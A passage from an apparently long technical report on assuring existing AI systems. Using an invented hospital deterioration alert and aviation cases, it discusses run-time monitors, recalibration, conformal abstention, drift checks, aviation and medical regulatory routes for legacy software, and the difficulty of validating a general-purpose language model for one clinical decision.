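The managers of the invented hospital may want to keep their alert because they are waiting for better evidence or can't afford to replace it. They can't change the model, but they can change which patients it scores, which data reach it and what happens to its warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective relies on measures like these, though none of them supports a claim as broad as "the alert is safe".

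| Addition | What the hospital would do | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the use | Switch the alert off for dialysis patients | The alert scores only the kinds of patients on whom it passed its tests |
| Recalibrate | Adjust the scores to match local outcomes | Of patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% deteriorate |
| Separate | Keep the alert off the computers that run the bedside alarms | A crash in the alert cannot silence a bedside alarm |
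| Check the inputs | Block the score if the patient is a child or the pulse reading is impossible | The model scores only data within stated limits |
| Let it abstain | Show "no score" when the model is too uncertain | On average, at most a set share of patients get a wrong answer |
| Fall back | Switch to a plain rule when a monitor detects a fault | Staff still get advice of known quality after a detected fault |

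### Narrowing the use and adjusting the scores

Restricting a system to conditions where it works usually takes the least work of these measures. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after it lands. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the line using camera images. One version, trained only on simulated afternoon images, had a mean squared error of 3.3 in the afternoon, 3.9 in the morning and 68.9 at night. An operator with only this network could allow its use in daylight and ban it at night.

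The hospital could likewise switch off its alert for dialysis patients if tests showed that it misses too many of them. Its records would have to identify those patients reliably, and the nurses would have to know the alert was off. Otherwise, a nurse might take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

Recalibration corrects scores that are too high or too low for local patients. Suppose the developers trained the alert where 4% of patients deteriorated, whereas 2% do here. If deteriorating patients look alike to the model in both places, and so do the others, the hospital can correct the odds of each prediction:

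$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.02/0.98}{0.04/0.96} \approx 0.49 \times \text{old odds}.$$

A predicted risk of 20%, or odds of 0.25, then becomes about 11%. The hospital can check the result by grouping patients with similar scores and counting how many deteriorate. The correction leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. For that reason, the correction could not have repaired the risk score that Obermeyer's team studied, which ranked patients by the wrong outcome.

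### Separating the alert from other safeguards

A faulty alert can harm patients it never scores, for example by overloading a computer that also runs the bedside alarms. The hospital can prevent this by running the alert on a separate machine that can read patient data but can't send commands to other equipment. Engineers can verify this separation without knowing anything about the model.

People can undo the separation, though. If managers cut the nurses' observation rounds of patients because the alert monitors them, patients depend on the alert again, no matter how well engineers have isolated the software.

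### The monitor and fallback used in aviation

Aircraft engineers have a standard design for containing software they cannot fully verify, called run-time assurance. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) applies it to "complex functions", which have not gone through aviation's usual design process. They include neural networks and commercial software with no pedigree. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, describe a draft of the standard, in which the parts work together as follows:

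1. An input manager checks incoming data, for instance by comparing values from independent sensors, and passes trustworthy data to the other safety components.
2. The complex function calculates its output as usual.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the function's output, with limits that engineers set in advance.
4. If a value crosses a trigger threshold, the monitor tells a switch to disconnect the complex function and connect a recovery function. The switch lets only one output through at a time.
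5. The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state, even if it flies less efficiently. The monitor may later hand back control, but engineers have to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

The trigger threshold has to leave enough time for the recovery. One of the draft's examples is a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over unpopulated land. If an aircraft crosses a virtual fence, the system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. Suppose such an aircraft flies at 30 metres a second, the monitor and switch take two seconds to react, and the aircraft travels another 250 metres before it comes down. The fence must then be at least

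$$30 \times 2 + 250 = 310$$

metres from the nearest populated area.

Engineers can verify this monitor because its task is much simpler than the autopilot's. It needs only the aircraft's position and speed and the location of the fence, and "do not cross this line" is an exact requirement. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) generally require the safety layer to be simpler to specify and validate than the function it monitors. A verified layer that meets this condition can also justify the high prior confidence that shortens operational testing.

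Containment still takes a lot of work. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. Every condition in which the complex function operates also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers have to add it or forbid operation in that condition. In return, developers should be able to update the complex function later with few changes to the original certification.

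Specialists disagree about how much checking the complex function still needs. ASTM International presents run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition to assurance during design. Brat and Pai would keep all the usual obligations for the complex function, because hazards can emerge when the parts interact. They also cite the standard's own warning against using run-time assurance as a substitute for good design.

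Relying on a monitor calls for caution because the number of dangerous outputs it misses depends on how many the function produces. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous output in 100. If the function produces ten a year, one gets past the monitor every ten years on average. If it produces 1,000, ten get past every year.

Some military aircraft already carry such a system, called Auto-GCAS. It warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot does not respond, takes control and flies the aircraft to safety. The method is less settled for learned functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-sponsored study published in June, assessed run-time assurance and planning for failures in flight as ways to reduce risk. It calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models, new standards and certification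 processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project ended in September 2024, so its findings may not reflect later work. AVSI, an aerospace research group, has also asked whether run-time monitors can work for every use of machine learning, and when they cannot.

### A monitor on the ward

A monitor is much less helpful for the hospital alert. The alert misses 500 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorate each year, and the hospital's limit is 50, so a monitor would have to catch 450 of the 500, or 90%. But a system that could do that would probably be a better alert, and the hospital could use it alone. A monitor is more useful on an aircraft because recognising that the aircraft is near a fence is much easier than flying it. In the hospital, the monitor would have to do the same job as the alert, which is to recognise that a patient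 is about to deteriorate.

A simple rule, such as calling a doctor whenever systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg, can still support a narrower safety claim. Engineers can verify such a rule completely, but first someone has to write requirements that specify how recent the reading must be, what happens if it is missing, and how many extra calls the doctors can handle.

The rule also needs some independence from the alert. Brat and Pai recommend that whatever makes the main function fail should not also disable the monitor. If the rule and the alert depend on the same blood-pressure cuff, one loose connection can disable both.

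Safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use environmental, health and behaviour guards. On the ward, an environmental guard might check that the patient is an adult on a permitted ward, and a health guard might check that data are still arriving. A behaviour guard might flag a risk score that fell while the patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure were all getting worse. These checks would catch some faults, but the alert could pass all of them and still miss a deteriorating patient.

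### Knowing when to abstain

A model can also give no answer when it is uncertain, and conformal prediction is a way to decide when it should do so. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital can add it to an alert system that is already built.

The hospital first takes 999 patients whose outcomes it knows and whose records the developers did not use for training. It gives each patient a misfit score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model predicted a 30% risk and the patient deteriorated, the misfit is 0.7. If the patient stayed well, it is 0.3. The hospital sorts the $n$ scores and, for an error allowance $\alpha$, takes as its threshold the score in position

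$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 patients and an allowance of 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score.

For each new patient, the software calculates the misfit of each possible outcome and keeps those at or below the threshold. If it keeps only "will deteriorate" or only "will stay well", the alert gives that answer. If it keeps both or neither, the alert abstains.

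The method works because a new patient who comes from the same population as the other 999 is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The chance of ranking in the first 900 is therefore 90%, ignoring ties. If $C(X)$ is the set of outcomes kept for a patient with data $X$, and $Y$ is what happens, then

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This probability is an average over new patients drawn in the same way as the calibration patients, and over the possible calibration sets. It is not guaranteed for any one patient or subgroup. With a particular set of 999 calibration patients, the true probability will usually be between 88% and 92%. The error allowance also applies to all patients, including those for whom the alert abstains. If the alert abstains for half of the patients and all the errors fall in the other half, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong.

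Because so few patients deteriorate, an alert that never warned anyone would easily meet a 90% target averaged over all patients. The hospital should therefore calibrate on deteriorating patients alone. For an allowance of 5%, it would collect scores from 999 of these patients, which would take about a year, and set the threshold at the 950th smallest. On average, the alert would then wrongly clear, or fail to give any outcome for, at most 5% of deteriorating patients. To be 95% confident that the true rate for its particular threshold is no higher than 5%, the hospital would have to use roughly the 961st smallest score, which would mean more abstentions or false alarms.

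### When the patients change

The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the calibration set. Suppose the system makes errors on 28% of deteriorating dialysis patients and 8% of other deteriorating patients. If dialysis patients make up 10% of those who deteriorate, the overall error rate is 10%. If the hospital opens a larger kidney unit and their share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 14%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

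Clinical scores can shift a great deal between hospitals, so four health systems needed very different thresholds to flag 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's revised model. Each threshold acts much like a conformal threshold for sepsis patients with an error allowance of 40%, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss more than 40% of its sepsis cases. This is only indirect evidence about conformal prediction, because each health system had retrained the model, which may explain some of the difference. But it is a good reason for the hospital to calibrate on its own recent patients and to recalibrate whenever the model changes.

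The hospital also has to watch for changes over time, known as drift. Salako and Muhammad describe logging each decision with the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions. Reviewers then judge what the right output was using a rule fixed in advance, without relying on the software's own score.

About 250 of the hospital's patients deteriorate each quarter. An alert that misses 5% of them would miss 12 or 13. The hospital could investigate whenever the number of misses in a quarter reaches 19, which would happen by chance in about one quarter in 20 if the miss rate were still 5%. If the miss rate had doubled to 10%, the check would have about a 92% chance of detecting it, but by then the alert would have missed about a dozen extra patients.

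Other signs appear sooner, such as a change in the number of warnings a day or in the share of missing laboratory results. Another is how often the fallback takes over. The 2017 edition of the ASTM International standard noted that repeated recoveries during one flight may mean the complex function is not working properly. The hospital still has to count missed patients, because none of these signs measures them.

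### When no advice is unsafe

Blocking a bad output does not necessarily prevent harm. In the runway system that Paul and colleagues analyse, three cameras each feed a separate unit with its own network, and an input filter in each unit blocks images unlike the training data. Misleading output from all three units could be catastrophic, but so could losing all their output, because the aircraft might no longer be able to stay aligned with the runway. If fog made all three filters block their images at once, they would prevent misleading output but cause this loss.

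When an alert abstains, the nurse decides. If it abstains for 100 of the 1,000 deteriorating patients and nurses notice 80 of those without help, the other 20 go unnoticed. That is twice the hospital's limit of 10, even if the alert is right about everyone else.

Input filters also make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the hospital's 50,000 patients are unlike those in the training data, and that a filter blocks 90% of these patients but also 5% of ordinary ones. It blocks 450 unfamiliar patients and misses 50. It also blocks 2,475 ordinary patients, who make up about 85% of all the patients it blocks.

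A network can also be wrong about an input that looks normal. Paul and colleagues note that, without information beyond the training data, it is usually impossible to tell at the time whether the output for a new input is correct. They leave such errors to the flight management system, which must announce a failure if the three units disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check could reveal a dirty camera lens. But if all three networks were trained on the same data and made the same error on a wet runway, their outputs would agree and the system would not announce a failure.

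The last safeguard is often a person. ASTM's standard allows a human to act as the recovery function, and on the ward this would be the nurse. But nurses may watch less closely if they hear that a safety monitor now checks the alert. Suppose the blood-pressure rule catches 50 of the 500 patients the alert misses. If nurses notice 80% of the patients the automated checks miss, adding the rule reduces the number who go unnoticed from 100 to 90. But if nurses then notice fewer than about 78%, more patients go unnoticed than before the hospital added the rule.

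### Keeping the system or rebuilding it

Safety measures added to a finished system can be enough when a simple check can detect the danger in time and a safe alternative exists. The cargo aircraft meets both conditions because its monitor can detect when the aircraft is near the fence, and ending the flight over empty land harms nobody on the ground. Restricting the system's use can also be enough if people can manage without it wherever it is switched off.

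Rebuilding is better when the system has to work in the conditions where it fails. Paul and colleagues also report results for a runway network trained on morning, afternoon, night and overcast images. Its error at night was 15.7, compared with 68.9 for the network trained only on afternoon images, though its afternoon error was slightly higher (3.7 instead of 3.3). A filter on the afternoon-only network could only have blocked the night images. The retrained network's error was still at least four times as high at night as in the other conditions, so an operator might still want to restrict it to daylight.

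If the hospital requires that no more than 5% of deteriorating patients be missed, it should replace its alert. Recalibration would not improve how the alert ranks patients, and the blood-pressure rule would catch too few of the missed patients. Lowering the alert's threshold would catch more patients but also cause more false alarms. If the hospital only wants to find some patients whom nurses would otherwise overlook, it could keep the alert on the wards where it works best, add the blood-pressure rule and leave the observation rounds unchanged.

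## What do regulators require in design, and what do they accept for systems already built?

The invented hospital can decide for itself whether to keep its alert, but a company that wants to sell one may need a regulator's approval. Regulators in aviation and medicine ask for some evidence that developers can only produce while building the system. They also have routes for older products that lack this evidence. In some of these routes, an expert judges that the product is safe enough. Others exempt the product, so its legal status doesn't show whether it is safe.

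### What aviation asks of developers

Engineers can trace each line of hand-written aviation software back to a requirement, but they can't do this with a trained network, because no single weight carries out a single requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore drafted a process called learning assurance, in which much of the evidence concerns the data and the training. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, describes the process for two levels of system. Level 1 systems, including those that only give advice, assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team.

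| Step | What developers have to show | If the model is already finished |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the model must do, in which conditions, and what data it needs | A buyer can write these for the new use |
| Data | Where the data came from, how people labelled and prepared them, and that test data stayed separate | A buyer can do this for a new test set, but needs the developers' records for the training data |
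| Plan for training | The type of model, the training method and the acceptable levels of error, all chosen beforehand | Too late |
| Training | The course of the training, results on validation data, and evidence that the process is repeatable | Only the developers' records can show this |
| Tests of the trained model | Accuracy on test data, and stable behaviour when inputs vary or conditions are bad | A buyer can repeat these tests |
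| Installation | That converting the model for its final computer did not change its behaviour | A buyer can check this with access to both versions |
| Final review | That the data and tests covered all the requirements and stated conditions | A buyer can do this for the new tests |

Developers first define the operating conditions for the whole system, then those for the model, which may be narrower. For example, developers might exclude heavy snow from the model's conditions if it performs poorly in snow. The model's conditions can also include details that a pilot would not consider, such as camera blur caused by vibration.

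The data then have to cover those conditions. One method EASA suggests is to divide each input's range into intervals and count the records in every combination. For the hospital alert, five inputs with ten intervals each would give 100,000 combinations, so a year's 50,000 admissions would leave at least half of them empty. Someone would have to judge which empty combinations matter and which no living patient could have. MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, found that such assessments usually take extensive expert work.

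Although anyone could run a statistical check of representativeness later, EASA wants developers to decide what the check must achieve before they choose a method. This is meant to stop them from justifying a result after the fact by picking whichever test their data happened to pass.

Before training, developers record the type of model, the loss function, and how much error and instability they will accept. During training, they keep the error curves and the validation results. Nobody can recreate these records from a finished network, because it contains only the final weights.

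Developers also have to analyse how stable the training process is. They can replace some of the training records, add labelling errors or change the random starting weights, and see how much the resulting models differ. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments show why this analysis is worth doing. A hospital that has only the finished model can't do it.

### A guarantee that can wait

One objective looks as if it belongs to development but can be met later with enough new data. Developers have to put a limit on the generalisation gap $G$, the difference between the model's error during development and its error in use. In a standard formula that EASA gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

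$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training records. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the type of model is. It is the largest number of suitably chosen records that such models could classify correctly whatever outcomes those records had.

With $d = 1{,}000$, 50,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 30 percentage points, which is too large to be useful on a ward. Lowering it to five points would take about 3.5 million records. The concept paper acknowledges that for neural networks these limits are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

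Developers can instead use a large separate test set to derive a limit that doesn't depend on how complicated the model is. By the formula Pai used for the taxiing equipment, 738 new independent cases are enough to measure an error rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The hospital could collect these cases years after the developers had finished.

The remaining tests can also be done later, but they take a lot of data. EASA wants performance results for every pair of the parameters that define the model's conditions. Five inputs with ten intervals each make 1,000 combinations when taken two at a time, compared with 100,000 when all five are taken together. But if 1,000 patients deteriorate in a year, each of the 1,000 combinations gets only ten of them on average, and 59 are needed to support a 5% miss rate.

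If the developers change the model after it does badly on the test data, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced their choices. The same guidance does not accept systems that continue to learn in use. It also asks applicants to assess whether users will lose skills, and to plan training to counter this. For the alert, this would mean checking whether nurses were getting worse at spotting deteriorating patients without help.

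### Models that someone else trained

Under the EASA paper, a company that wants to put a ready-trained commercial model into an aircraft system writes requirements for the new use, compares the model's original operating conditions with the new ones, switches off any functions it does not need, and builds its own test set. The company does not have to reconstruct the original training plan.

The buyer relies on the supplier's records for seven objectives, which cover the training environment, the generalisation limit, the results of training, any later compression of the model, the repeatability of the training, the model's bias and variance, and the stability of the learning algorithm. If the records are inadequate, the buyer has to meet these objectives itself. It can derive the generalisation limit from a new test set, but most of the others require access to the training process. A buyer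 with neither adequate records nor access would probably have to choose a different model or a less critical use.

The 2024 guidance applies its detailed data objectives only to the buyer's new test set. This is more lenient than one might expect, given that EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The buyer still can't ignore the training data altogether, because the test set must not share any records with them.

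### Rules still in draft

None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, is meant to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

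EASA (2026) published the next version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. Proposed Issue 03 adds systems that learn by trial and error, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and Level 3 operations, in which the human user may be absent.

Two of its ideas could help existing systems, if mefby's summary on a personal blog, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), is right. Operators could run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data. A system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for one level less assurance than usual, unless a failure would be catastrophic. Evidence about a system's results would then carry some of the weight that aviation has traditionally given to evidence about its development.

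The industry standard for machine learning in aviation, which Europe's EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE International calls ARP6983, is late. Their joint committee dates from 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) shows that the committee was aiming that month to publish in June 2026. The standard has not yet appeared, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026 and its supporting information and use cases as due in mid-2027.

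Meanwhile, authorities can set requirements for individual projects. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* does this because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. Applicants today therefore have to negotiate much of the required evidence with the authority, and should do so before training the model, while they can still produce it.

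### Specifying changes in advance

Medical regulators approve one version of a product, but retraining produces another. In 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise some changes before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

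In its guidance, FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change, write a protocol for carrying it out, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. The protocol covers data, retraining, tests with acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. The device has to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn an alert for adults into one for children.

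A plan for the hospital alert might allow the developers to retrain it every year on newer records with the same inputs. Each new version would have to flag all of 59 new deteriorating patients and raise no more than 27 false alarms a day. If a new version failed, the old one would stay in use.

The manufacturer has to choose the acceptance criteria carefully, because a test can reject good versions. Even if every new version missed only 1% of patients, the test on 59 patients would reject more than two of five annual updates on average. If the plan tested 124 patients and allowed two misses, it would reject fewer than one of the five on average. The manufacturer has to set these criteria before it sees the new model's results, so that it can't choose the more convenient test afterwards.

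Caption Guidance is an early example of software with a change control plan, which covers future modifications. It shows nurses and other people without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later drew attention to the manufacturer's use of the plan. A manufacturer with such a plan still needs evidence for the first version to pass FDA's review.

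Such a plan has to specify requirements, the properties that every future version must keep, so developers who never stated what their product must do would struggle to write one. "Retrain whenever accuracy improves" would not be enough, because a new version could have a higher AUROC and still miss more dialysis patients.

### Decision support that FDA never reviews

Some decision-support software never reaches FDA. Under a US law from 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains:

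- It does not analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic test, or patterns from equipment that records signals, such as an electrocardiograph.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

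The current version, from January 2026, is somewhat more permissive than the previous one. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software otherwise meets the conditions.

A reminder that a patient with diabetes is due for an eye test would normally meet all four. The hospital's deterioration alert probably would not, because the nurses can't see what produced a high score and may have only minutes to respond. FDA has treated comparable software as a device, including Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis prediction tool it authorised in 2024.

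If software meets the conditions, FDA requires no evidence. The developer does not have to submit test results, keep design records, run a trial, report injuries or seek approval for new versions. A hospital can still ask for these things in its contract. "Not a medical device" means that Congress put the software outside FDA's authority, not that FDA examined it and found it safe.

The fourth condition concerns whether professionals can review a recommendation, but that ability protects patients only if professionals use it. Suppose the software gives reasons for every recommendation, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. If doctors carefully review half of those 100 and catch 80% of the errors they review, they catch 40 and act on the other 60.

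EASA outlines a stricter rule for software tools in aviation organisations. A tool may not need a formal assessment if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need one if people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification. This rule would require an assessment if applied to the same doctors. According to the paper, placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

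### The EU's design-stage duties

In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device, and in most cases an independent body has to assess it. If such a device uses AI, the AI Act of 2024 generally classes it as high-risk, which places further duties on the company that develops it or sells it under its own name.

| Article | Duty | For the deterioration alert |
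|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage foreseeable risks, and test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | Fix the acceptable miss rate before testing |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, record their origin and preparation, and look for bias and gaps | Record which patients the developers left out |
| 11 | Complete the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date | Explain why the model ignores lactate |
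| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Let reviewers find out what happened before a missed warning |
| 13 | Tell users what the system is for, how accurate it is and where its limits lie | State that nobody tested it on children |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | Help nurses stay aware of automation bias |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Handle missing laboratory results safely |

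Annex IV requires the documentation to state the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from and how they were labelled. Test reports must be dated and signed. The documentation must also cover any changes the company has planned in advance, which it can later make without a new assessment, as with the FDA's plans.

Engineers could add event logs, better instructions and an override button to the hypothetical alert now. They could also set thresholds and run new tests against them. But if the vendor has lost its records of the training data and design choices, it could not recover that information by writing a plausible account years later, even if the account completed the file.

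Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not limit how many deteriorating patients an alert may miss. The company proposes and justifies a figure, so an assessor has to check whether it follows from an analysis of harm to patients or merely matches the accuracy the model achieved.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, gives companies more time than the original Act did. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Emergency triage systems are on the Annex III list. A deterioration alert that is high-risk because it is a medical device falls under the later date.

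The Act does not apply these articles directly to aircraft equipment, but it requires the EU's aviation rules to take them into account, which EASA's 2025 proposal is meant to do.

### Routes for systems that already exist

Four well-known documents contain routes for software built before, or outside, the current rules.

| Route | What takes the place of the missing design record | What the result is |
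|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, proven in use | A documented operating history of the same configuration in similar conditions | A technical finding |
| IEC 61508, assessment of non-compliant development | New requirements, plus analysis, review and tests of the existing design | A technical finding |
| DO-178C, service history | Relevant service, controlled versions and reliable problem reports | A technical finding that an aviation authority has to accept |
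| IEC 62304, legacy software | A risk assessment, experience from the market, missing documents where they would reduce risk, and system tests | The manufacturer's own technical justification, open only to software already lawfully on sale |
| AI Act, Article 111 | Nothing | A legal exemption |

IEC 61508 is a general safety standard for electronic systems in industry. Its "proven in use" route requires that a component have a clearly limited function and that documents show dangerous design faults are unlikely. The component's operating history must also meet conditions like those Ladkin and Littlewood set out, and the statistics from that history determine how strong a claim it supports.

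DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, also lets applicants use service history as evidence. They have to show from it that the software is as safe as the usual process would have made it. The authority considers how well the company controlled versions, how reliably users reported problems, how long the software has been in service, how often it failed and whether it will do the same job in a similar environment. It may accept the history in place of some of the usual evidence and still require the rest.

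Both routes suit a product that stays the same for years. If a vendor updates its alert every three months, 700 hospitals provide 175 hospital-years of experience with each version, provided they all run the same one. Hospitals can retrain Epic's revised sepsis model, so it would not qualify as one product with a common history. The hospitals would also need to record the patients the alert missed, but a nurse who never got a warning has no particular reason to file a report about the software.

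### Examining or rebuilding the design

When there is too little operating history, assessors can examine the software itself. The other IEC 61508 route, for software that was not developed to the standard, starts with a requirements specification for the new use that is as precise as one for new software. The company then needs enough design documentation to show that the software meets the specification. It also needs evidence that people systematically tested and reviewed all parts of the design and code, and that they identified the credible ways it could fail.

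Under this route, a company can therefore produce design evidence late, but it cannot replace that evidence with a large black-box test. DO-178C similarly allows engineers to regenerate missing documents, such as a design description, by reverse engineering the finished software.

This works well for a conventional program because every decision is in the code, even if the reason for it is lost. If a pump controller contains the line "if pressure exceeds 8 bar, close the valve", an engineer can write down the behaviour, ask a process expert whether 8 bar is right, and test values on both sides of the limit.

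A learned alert's code is mostly routine arithmetic, and its decisions depend on the weights. A reviewer could read every line, find no mistakes and still not know that the model underestimates risk for dialysis patients. Tests and proofs can expose some of these faults, but reverse engineering cannot recover which data the developers chose. Adding simple checks around the alert can make it more practical to validate after it is built, since engineers can fully review the checks and make weaker claims about the model.

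### Legacy medical software

IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, has had a clause on legacy software since 2015. The clause covers products that are legally on the market but without enough evidence that their developers followed the current standard.

The manufacturer first reviews what users have reported, including incidents and near misses, and assesses the risks of continued use. It then compares its existing documents with those the standard requires. For each missing document, it considers how much writing it now would reduce risk. At a minimum, it needs records of tests on the complete software system. Finally, it writes down which version it will continue to use and why this is acceptable.

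For the alert, a requirement on missing laboratory results would be worth writing, because a badly chosen default value could hide a patient's deterioration, but a diagram of the code's modules might not be worth the effort. The clause concentrates the work on documents that affect patients, but it leaves much of the judgement to the manufacturer, which has an interest in finding that its product may stay on sale. A hospital should therefore read the risk assessment rather than rely on a statement that the software conforms to IEC 62304.

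### Exempt until it changes

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the high-risk duties start to apply are generally exempt from those duties unless their design changes significantly. The article requires no substitute evidence for exempt systems. The exemption spares companies from having to rebuild every existing product at once, and medical devices must still comply with medical device law. However, two identical alerts could be subject to different duties under the AI Act because one went on sale a month earlier.

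The exemption may also discourage improvement. Suppose a vendor finds that its exempt alert performs badly on women and could fix this by adding inputs and retraining on better data. If that counts as a significant change in design, the improved alert must meet all the high-risk duties, while the faulty one can stay exempt. The vendor might then prefer to adjust the threshold slightly, which would not change how the alert ranks patients.

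Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. These could include alerts in some public hospitals. Their vendors would then need to document training data that developers may have collected more than ten years earlier. A vendor that no longer has those records can write new requirements and run new tests, but it may have to train a new model before it can say what data its alert was trained on.

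## Can a general-purpose language model be validated for one decision?

A general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and people then use it for anything they can put into writing. A hospital that buys one starts without the training records, because suppliers disclose little about their data. Suppose a supplier offers the invented hospital such a model to replace its alert. The model would read each nursing note with the patient's latest observations and recommend either calling a doctor or continuing as before.

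This tool would be harder to validate than the alert. Its developers did not train it for this decision, and the hospital can't tell whether the training text included the published cases that a tester might use. Because the notes are free text, nobody can list the possible inputs, and two nurses who describe the same patient differently may get different advice. The supplier may also replace the model before the hospital finishes testing it.

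### The same patient in different words

If a note contains 20 findings and a nurse could phrase each in three ways, the same facts can produce $3^{20}$ notes, or about 3.5 billion. Differences in wording can change a model's advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe two people who sent a model very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

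Some variation is random. A language model gives each possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software usually picks one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often the software picks a word with a lower score. Suppose "urgent" scores 0.5 more than "routine" and no other word is likely. The software writes "urgent" 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.1. But if the scores differ by only 0.02, it still writes "routine" 45% of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

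A low temperature makes the advice more repeatable, but not necessarily correct. The advice can still vary with the wording of a note, because a new phrasing changes the scores themselves. The hospital would therefore have to test the tool on notes its own nurses wrote, with their abbreviations and omissions, since a tester's tidy notes would not represent them.

### A model alone and a model with a user

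The two messages about the haemorrhage come from an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Bean and colleagues gave them medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home.

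When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models did so in only 66% to 73% of cases. Participants using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Participants using a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

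Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were poor at choosing among them.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using the models scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also used language models to simulate participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did not do well on the same scenarios as people did. The invented hospital should therefore be wary of testing its tool with simulated nurses.

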